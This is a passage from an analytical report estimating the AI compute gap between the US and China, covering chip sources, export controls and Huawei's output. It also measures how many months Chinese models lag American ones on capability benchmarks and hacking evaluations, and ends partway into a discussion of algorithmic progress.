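| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Renting chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese production rest largely on company reports. Those for smuggling in 2025 and for renting come from simulations that draw each unknown at random from a plausible range, many thousands of times. These simulated figures are fragile. For example, news of a single alleged smuggling scheme, involving executives of the server maker Supermicro, raised the 2025 smuggling estimate from 240,000 to 312,000. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, also came to about 2.8 million, but its author is confident in that number only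 to within an order of magnitude.

Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Her count leaves out rented chips. ChinaTalk's total without rented chips is 1.8 million, or 2 million using her smuggling figure, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

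The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and IFP estimates that roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the US. That would give the US 15 million, about five times as much as China, or three to eight times as much over ChinaTalk's range. This comparison counts some chips twice, because Chinese companies rent some of the chips in the US. Epoch AI gets a ratio of seven from customs records and production data, which suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI counts chips by location, so its figure for China leaves out compute rented elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 75 percent of the performance in its dataset in the US and 15 percent in China, which is also a ratio of five.

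Peak speed is an imperfect measure. Chinese chips tend to fall further short of their rated speed because their software is less mature. But Chinese companies also bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. Although its peak arithmetic speed is low, it moves data quickly, which suits it to running finished models. ChinaTalk counts these chips as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, so the gap in inference compute may be smaller than the totals imply.

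80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, says the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. The ChinaTalk essay on drafting attributes the same ratio to IFP but applies it to the top laboratories in each country. That reading fits the other evidence better. If the US had 15 million H100-equivalents, a 16-fold national gap would leave China with about 940,000, barely more than its own chipmakers have supplied. The US stock has grown since the end of 2025, though, so the national ratio may have moved some way towards 16.

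### Company budgets

The largest American and Chinese developers matter more to this question than the average ones. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using more than 10 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is at least 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with 2.8 million for all of China.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's data on AI companies, and OpenAI's lead over both is even larger. But MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have far more money. Epoch AI says it doesn't have enough data on overall compute budgets to track the gap over time. By the AI Futures Project's rougher estimate, Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, so Google and OpenAI have five to fifteen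 times as much as DeepSeek.

Comparisons of capital spending give lower ratios. Chris McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. He wrote the analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations after the US announced in December 2025 that it would allow some chip sales. He cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio will rise to nine by 2027, which would put 2026 between seven and nine. The AI Futures Project estimates from public reports that American companies spent about four times as much on AI chips in 2025 as Chinese companies did. It also estimates that export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, so four times the spending would buy 6.4 times the compute.

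McGuire attributes low Chinese spending mainly to a shortage of chips to buy. If he is right, the spending gap is partly a result of the compute gap, and it would shrink quickly if the US relaxed its controls. Money may still limit start-ups. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Fortune (2026) reports a much wider gap in private investment in 2025, with $285.9 billion in the US, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. But that figure covers only money from investors, and a company like ByteDance can pay for data centres out of its own revenue.

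### Single training runs

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It estimates that OpenAI used ten times as much, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, to train o1, its first reasoning model. The o1 figure is a guess based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the later stages of training added little compute. If the guess is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 30.

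Ho finds that the gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs has grown, though not dramatically. He warns against reading too much into this, because a country's largest run doesn't always produce its best model. He suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro were inefficient for their size.

The size of data centres gives a better idea of what each side could train next. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

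Even so, Horinger is large by the standards of past models. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the site ran at 30 percent of its peak for three months, it could complete a training run of about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 50 times the estimate for R1. Poor software or failing chips could lower that figure a lot. Chinese developers could still carry out large training runs despite their lack of compute, but they would have to give up other uses of their chips to do so.

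| What the ratio compares | Leader to follower |
|---|---|
| AI compute in the US and compute available to China, including rented chips | 5 (range 3 to 8) |
| AI compute sold since 2022, by country where it ended up | 7 |
| Cloud companies' investment in AI data centres, late 2025 | 7 |
| Training compute of o1 and R1 | 10 (speculative) |
| Compute spending of Anthropic and of MiniMax plus Zhipu, 2025 | over 10 |
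| Capacity of Colossus 2 and Horinger, 2026 | 14 |
| Compute of the top laboratories in each country | 16 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 23 |
| Compute produced by Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | about 25 |

Lin's lower figure is a good estimate of the compute gap between a Chinese laboratory and OpenAI or Anthropic, but none of these comparisons supports his upper figure.

### Export controls and the H200

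In October 2022 the US banned exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower links to other chips for a year, until the US banned those too. Nvidia next sold them the H20, until April 2025. In December 2024 the US also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors.

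The Trump administration then loosened the policy, saying in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 3 million of them would have roughly doubled ChinaTalk's total for China.

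Sales did not reach that scale. According to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese government told AI companies to hold off on buying to protect its own chip industry. IFP reports that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly moved production capacity to newer chips for American customers. Those H200s would add less than a tenth to China's compute. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (November 2026) still described H200 shipments as limited and under licence. Meanwhile, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI, mostly gaming and design models that fall just under the export limits.

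### Rented chips

Until late 2026, the controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent them in Malaysia. By ChinaTalk's count, renting is the largest single source of Chinese compute, at 36 percent. IFP estimates a lower share, a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

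Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that such chips are much use for this, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the distance to Beijing hardly matters for training once the data is at the site. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on about 300 rented servers and planned to fly home with it. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

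On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this practice. According to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*, it restricts data centres abroad from providing substantial computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, as are commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media posts. Business Standard says the rule starts on 19 November, while Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says the requirements take effect after 90 days.

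If China lost all its rented compute, the national ratio would rise by a third on IFP's estimate for the end of 2026, and by more than half, from about five to about eight, on ChinaTalk's. But companies will probably keep some of it through exemptions, licences or disguised ownership. Early reports suggest the new rule is having an effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported unused capacity in Asian data centres. These reports cover only a few weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether the loss will last or is a temporary disruption caused by the rule.

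### What Huawei can make

Anthropic's policy paper says Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and concludes that the gap appears to be widening. Both figures come from the "aggressive" scenario in McGuire's analysis, in which he deliberately assumes that Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect: 800,000 in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his central scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its compute falls from under 3 percent of Nvidia's to 1 percent by 2027. Anthropic used the numbers least favourable to its own argument without saying that they were an upper estimate.

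Venkat Somala of Epoch AI reached a similar result in September 2026 by a different method, estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support. His central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, against 5.9 million Nvidia chips, with the power of 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's computing power at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent across his range. The central percentage matches McGuire's high figure for 2026 even though Somala expects fewer Huawei chips, partly because he also expects fewer Nvidia chips.

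Huawei's output depends on supplies that are running out. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower type, and most of the rest use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only the Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. Somala calculates that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. By 2028, he expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 as Chinese factories expand and the compute-per-gigabyte ratio to rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, which would still leave a gap of about a hundredfold.

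These estimates compare two companies, so they don't translate directly into a national ratio. Other Chinese designers supplied more than a fifth of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's count. American developers also use chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei is likely to make in the whole year.

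*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the best Western chip was only three times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2025, compared with about ten times in 2018. China's bigger problem was volume. Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Fewer than half of the chips that SMIC made for Huawei reportedly worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

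By 2026 the gap in speed had widened as well. Somala puts Nvidia's B300 at nearly seven times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 and expects a ratio of 17.5 in 2027. Some of the change is because the 2025 comparison used 16-bit numbers and this one uses 4-bit numbers, for which Nvidia has optimised its newer chips. But the 950 is also worse than Huawei's previous chip on some measures. Huawei made its processors smaller, probably because SMIC produces too many defects in large ones.

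The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is smaller per dollar than per chip. At assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two are equal in memory speed per dollar. Huawei also plans to link up to 8,192 chips in one system, while Nvidia links 72 more tightly. Whether such large systems make up for slower chips depends on software, which remains a weakness for Huawei. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips.

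### Pooling compute in one project

A country with less compute could still match its rival's largest project by putting most of its chips into a single project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools two-thirds of its compute and so stays within three to six months of the US.

The calculation still holds with newer figures. Two-thirds of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates would be about 1.9 million, close to the low end of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's lower estimate of China's share is 10 percent of the world's compute. Pooling two-thirds of that would give a single project about 7 percent, and the leading American company would have two to three times as much.

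The chips would be hard to combine. They include several generations of Nvidia and Huawei hardware with incompatible software, and over a third are in other countries, beyond Beijing's direct control. Many are also serving customers, whom the government would have to cut off or move elsewhere. In the scenario, China begins pooling chips in 2026, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered Huawei chips separately that year, according to Tom's Hardware. Blablová and Rahman saw the same fragmentation in 2025, when dozens of Chinese developers were competing for a small supply.

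Pooling is also a one-off gain. It could shrink the gap between the largest projects severalfold within a year or two, but after that the gap would follow the national ratio again. The leaders are also concentrating their compute, and Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's total. The argument for pooling is strongest if the decisive period is short and comes soon, as the AI Futures Project expects.

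### What could change the gap by 2028

China's access to foreign chips matters more over the next two years than Huawei's production. About two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's count comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented. Somala estimates that Nvidia's output will grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 100 million in 2028. If output is 48 million in 2027 and three-quarters of the three-year total stays in the US, the US would have about 143 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. If China kept what it has now and added only Huawei's output, limited to Chinese memory after 2026, it would have about 5 million, and the US would have 27 times as much compute. If China instead obtained a tenth of all the new compute, the US would have seven times as much, about the same ratio as today. But Huawei would supply only 2 or 3 million of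 the 17 million H100-equivalents this requires, and the rest would have to come from abroad or from other Chinese designers.

The projection leaves out Google's chips, worn-out hardware and China's smaller chipmakers, so its exact ratios are unreliable. But it suggests that even a strict cut-off would not produce a hundredfold gap in total compute by 2028.

McGuire and Somala expect the production gap to persist or widen. Anthropic cites a study's estimate of an 11-fold American advantage in compute if the US tightens its controls. The AI Futures Project expected the national shares to stay about the same through 2027. Ho thinks the overall gap probably hasn't changed much so far and is unlikely to narrow within two or three years, but he is much less sure about later years.

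Some financial and industry analysts are more optimistic about China. Bernstein Research forecasts, according to Forkast, that Chinese companies will supply 55 percent of the country's AI chips by 2027 and that production capacity will exceed demand in 2028. This could happen without the gap narrowing, since a country can meet its own demand and still have far less compute than its rival. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* makes a more relevant claim, that China is only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory and has a chance to catch up around 2028. Somala puts the lag at two generations and calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would produce only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

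Large H200 sales, weak enforcement of the November rule or slower construction in the US could narrow the gap before then. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs sees the ageing US power grid as a possible bottleneck, while China has plenty of electricity. Chinese production is unlikely to matter as much until the 2030s. Somala doesn't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, he projects that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most about a fifth of what he expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

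## How far behind developers with less compute are

On most broad tests, Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones by four to eight months, though on a few popular rankings they have come within weeks of them. The figures differ mainly because people use different tests and measure the lag in different ways.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was as capable as the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published figures are usually backward-looking because they can be calculated from past scores, while the forward-looking lag is a forecast. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

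The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Suppose the leader keeps up this pace and the follower is 7 points behind, where the leader was six months ago. A follower that also gains 14 points a year will reach the leader's present level in six months, but one that gains 10 points a year will need more than eight. A sudden jump by the leader also lengthens the forward-looking lag. If the leader's newest model is 4 points above its trend, the backward-looking lag is still six months, but the follower has 11 points to make up, which takes more than nine months even at the leader's usual pace.

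Developers also release models at intervals, so the measured lag depends on which releases one compares. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table from that spring. The best American model at the time had 157.7, which put Kimi about five months behind at 14 points a year. Three days later OpenAI released a model with 159.4, and the lag grew to almost seven months. The lag is five months on both dates if one counts instead from the release of the first American model to score at least 151.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. To smooth out such jumps, scaling01 also fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the time between the lines.

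### Why the rankings disagree

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI has two constants for each benchmark. The difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together with the models' capabilities, choosing the values that bring predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A model doesn't need to take every benchmark, and a benchmark that is far too easy has little influence on the ranking of strong models. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). According to Epoch AI, this method can compare models across periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy.

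The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of a fixed set of tests, including office work, coding in a terminal and customer service (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to scaling01, such agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight, and the index does not adjust for how hard each test is. It therefore measures everyday usefulness better than general capability. A trailing developer whose models do well on common tasks but badly on very hard ones will look closer to the leader on this index than on the ECI.

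Arena, a third popular source, ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. Voters can reward an attractive web page as much as a difficult piece of reasoning, and they can't easily judge answers to problems they couldn't solve themselves.

### Measurements up to June 2026

Since 2023, the model with the highest ECI has always been American. In Epoch AI's data, which run to the end of 2025, Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For the best open-weight models, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Four months is probably a low estimate, because the leaders would need about seven months to gain 8 points at their usual pace. The timing of the leaders' jumps may explain some of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 4 points more than GPT-5.1, which had come out five days earlier, so a follower with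 a score between the two is well behind in points but not in months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag on hacking tasks. Two Chinese models each had five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had them attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan.

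AISI's overall estimate of the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The midpoint fell from eight months to five and a half, but some commentators made the change sound larger. "What took 10 months now takes four," the technology chief of an Indian company told NDTV for *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, comparing the longest of the older lags with the shortest of the new ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already used outside data in December 2025 to put the general lag of open models at four to eight months. AISI also warns that it can't tell from its new result whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

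The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, two of which use questions that aren't public, and found it about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months before it. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro solved 46 percent of a set of abstract puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent. V4 Pro also scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on translating programs from one programming language to another, but the two were nearly equal in mathematics. CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's, but applies to individual tasks. On its scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it would solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

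In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly constant one. CAISI does belong to a government competing with China, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favourable to China. It found GLM-5.2 level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2 and, on hacking, with the four-month-old Opus 4.6. AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks.

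### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, previously one of the largest open-weight models. In the results Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. K3 also came first in Arena's front-end coding tests, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

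But Moonshot's list was a poor test of general ability. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. That puts its lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months on the fitted trends.

scaling01 then calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, using early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot. That score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

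The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the time between two neighbouring releases, not the uncertainty in K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 90 percent interval for that score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. The top of the interval matches GPT-5.5, released in April, and the bottom roughly matches GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, so K3 could have been three to seven months behind. The score also leaves out the web design and chip programming tasks on which K3 did best, so it may rise with more data.

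K3 did much worse on difficult hacking tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which GLM-5.2 had not done in AISI's earlier tests. The two institutes didn't convert these results into months.

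The projected lag is also longer. scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, by converting its score on Anthropic's version of the index. If Moonshot and Zhipu kept improving at their past rates, both would reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview. A trend line through the best Chinese models from all developers reaches that score in March 2027, a lag of 11 months.

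K3 came out 3.3 months after Mythos Preview and still scored 5.5 points lower. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that rate it would need almost five more months to catch up, for a total lag of roughly eight months. This estimate is longer than K3's backward-looking lag because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward. A single large step by a Chinese developer could likewise shorten the estimate by months.

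### From August to December 2026

By mid-September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as American companies released new models, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, tied with K3 at 60 points on that index, 3 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI found a much larger gap when it compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Claude Opus 5.5, estimating it at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware.

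| Follower's model | Tests | Lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | US government, five fields | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | British government, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | US government, all fields | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | British government, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | British government, simulated networks | almost 7 months |
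| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, July | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| GLM-5.3, August | Epoch AI's comparison with Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

By late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18 since August, but Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests. The increase therefore doesn't show how much ground they had lost. Tom's Hardware suggested that limits on rented chips and distillation might increase the lag to nine months, but gave no calculation for this projection. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an 80,000 Hours article from late 2026, still puts the lag at about six and a half months.

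Other reports from the same year describe a gap that has almost closed. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by only 3 percent on LiveBench, down from 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.7 percent. But a percentage gap on a test with a maximum score doesn't measure how far behind a model is in time. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 percent more points. The scores don't show when an American model first reached 81.1.

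Figures like these may help explain why many people in the US still see China as catching up or even winning, although evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, a pattern the researcher Zilan Qian describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

### Is the measured lag too short or too long?

Developers can make their models look better than they are by tuning them to well-known benchmarks. This shortens the measured lag only if followers do it more than leaders, or if their models then do worse on unfamiliar tasks. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a remarkable number of laboratories tune their models in subtle ways, and many buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The article still predicts that GLM-5.3 will be narrower than the leading American models. This fits the results of CAISI's unpublished programming test, on which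 GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent, although Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models when they are too easy. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models all scored between 95 and 100 percent. Near-perfect scores on school competition problems don't show whether the Chinese models can match the leaders on research mathematics, and K3's poor result on FrontierMath suggests that at least K3 can't.

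American companies also have models they haven't released. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 thinks that American companies hold back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over the models' hacking and weapons capabilities, and that more thorough safety tests could add another month to the lag. Chinese developers also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lag, and nobody outside the companies knows that difference.

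The compute a model needs for each answer is harder to judge. K3 needs more tokens than American models to reason through a problem, according to scaling01, and may have almost twice as many parameters as Opus 4.8. On this view, K3 partly makes up for weaker methods with more compute per answer, and a country with few chips could run fewer copies of it. Scaling01 therefore thinks the ECI understates the lag.

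The Chinese models were cheaper to use, however. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. A customer could use the savings to let a cheaper model try several times. But these estimates rest on advertised prices, which depend on profit margins as well as costs. A Chinese company that accepts a small margin to win customers may use as much compute per answer as its American rival.

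Some features of the tests make followers look worse than they are. AISI didn't optimize its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In the hacking tests of K3, AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. The gap between the versions the public can use is therefore smaller than these results suggest.

The measured lag is still more likely to understate the real lag than to overstate it. CAISI's tests, some of which developers can't train on, put the lag at six to eight months, near the top of the usual range. But none of these corrections seems large enough to raise a six-month lag to a year or more.

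### A shorter lag than the compute gap predicts

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold compute gap means a lag of ten months, and the estimated 16-fold gap between the top laboratories in each country means a lag of about 12 months. At that rate, the observed lag of about six and a half months corresponds to a gap of about fourfold.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. K2 Thinking's ECI was 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed less than seven months earlier. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored only 2.4 points higher than K2 Thinking, though it may have taken more than a hundred times as much training compute. xAI seems to have used its compute poorly, so a hundredfold advantage could be worth more to another developer.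 Still, the comparison shows that training compute alone is a poor guide to how good a model will be.

One possible explanation is that effective compute grows much faster than 15-fold a year. For that growth alone to turn a tenfold gap into a lag of six and a half months, it would have to be about 70-fold a year. Physical compute grows fivefold a year, so algorithms would have to become 14 times as efficient every year, or 33 times if the gap is 16-fold. If efficiency improves more slowly than that, followers must be saving compute in ways that the leaders can't, or the leaders must be spending much of their extra compute on things that don't raise these scores.

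## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things. Some of these rates are high enough to explain by themselves why Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months, while others are too low.

### Pre-training from 2012 to 2023

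In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they could find the parameter count, training data size and error on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection.

Their formula is the Chinchilla law with time added. Better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more training tokens than it really has:

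effective N = N × e^(n × years)

effective D = D × e^(d × years)

The yearly rates n and d are those that best fit the measured errors. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. In the preferred fit, it doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed for a given error therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

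Even that interval is probably too narrow. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten best gave a similar doubling time of 7.8 months but an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Anson Ho, one of the team's two lead authors, reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that a recalculation with newer data put the yearly improvement anywhere from 1.5 to 64 times.

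The central trend, compounded from 2014 to 2023, amounts to a 22,000-fold gain, but no gain that large appears in the data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, apparently because the most important innovations help mainly at larger scale.

Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets in the same years, so a statistical fit can easily misattribute the gains from one to the other. The fit also can't separate better algorithms from better data, and it treats all developers at a given date as equally good, although some clearly had better methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal"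 to his own work.

Other estimates are close to 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares two of them with Epoch's. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the rate at about 4 times a year, and a study of the falling price of running open-weight models found 3 times a year after correcting for cheaper hardware. The agreement is encouraging, but Amodei's figure is a guess and the price study covers running models, not training them. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only about 1.6 times a year with the data and model size held fixed, which excludes gains from better data and from a better split of compute between parameters and tokens.

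### One capability score for many benchmarks

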